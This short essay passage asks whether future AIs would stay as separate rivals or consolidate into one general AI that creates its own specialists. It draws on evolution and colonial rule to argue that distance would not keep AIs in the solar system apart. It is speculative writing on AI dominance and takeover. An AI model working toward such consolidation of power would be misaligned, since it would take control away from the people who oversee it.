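Rivals might also stay separate because each does some things better than a merged AI would. Evolution hasn't produced one organism that replaces all the others, partly because any successful species creates opportunities for predators, parasites and competitors. Something similar could happen among AIs if specialists keep an advantage. But if greater general intelligence helps with everything, a single AI could create its own specialists, and independent ones would have little to offer it. The recent success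 of large general models is some evidence for the second possibility, though it came while their developers were still competing with one another.

Distance is unlikely to keep AIs in the solar system apart. Light takes a few hours to travel from the Sun to the outer planets, and European governments ruled overseas colonies for centuries with letters that took months to arrive.
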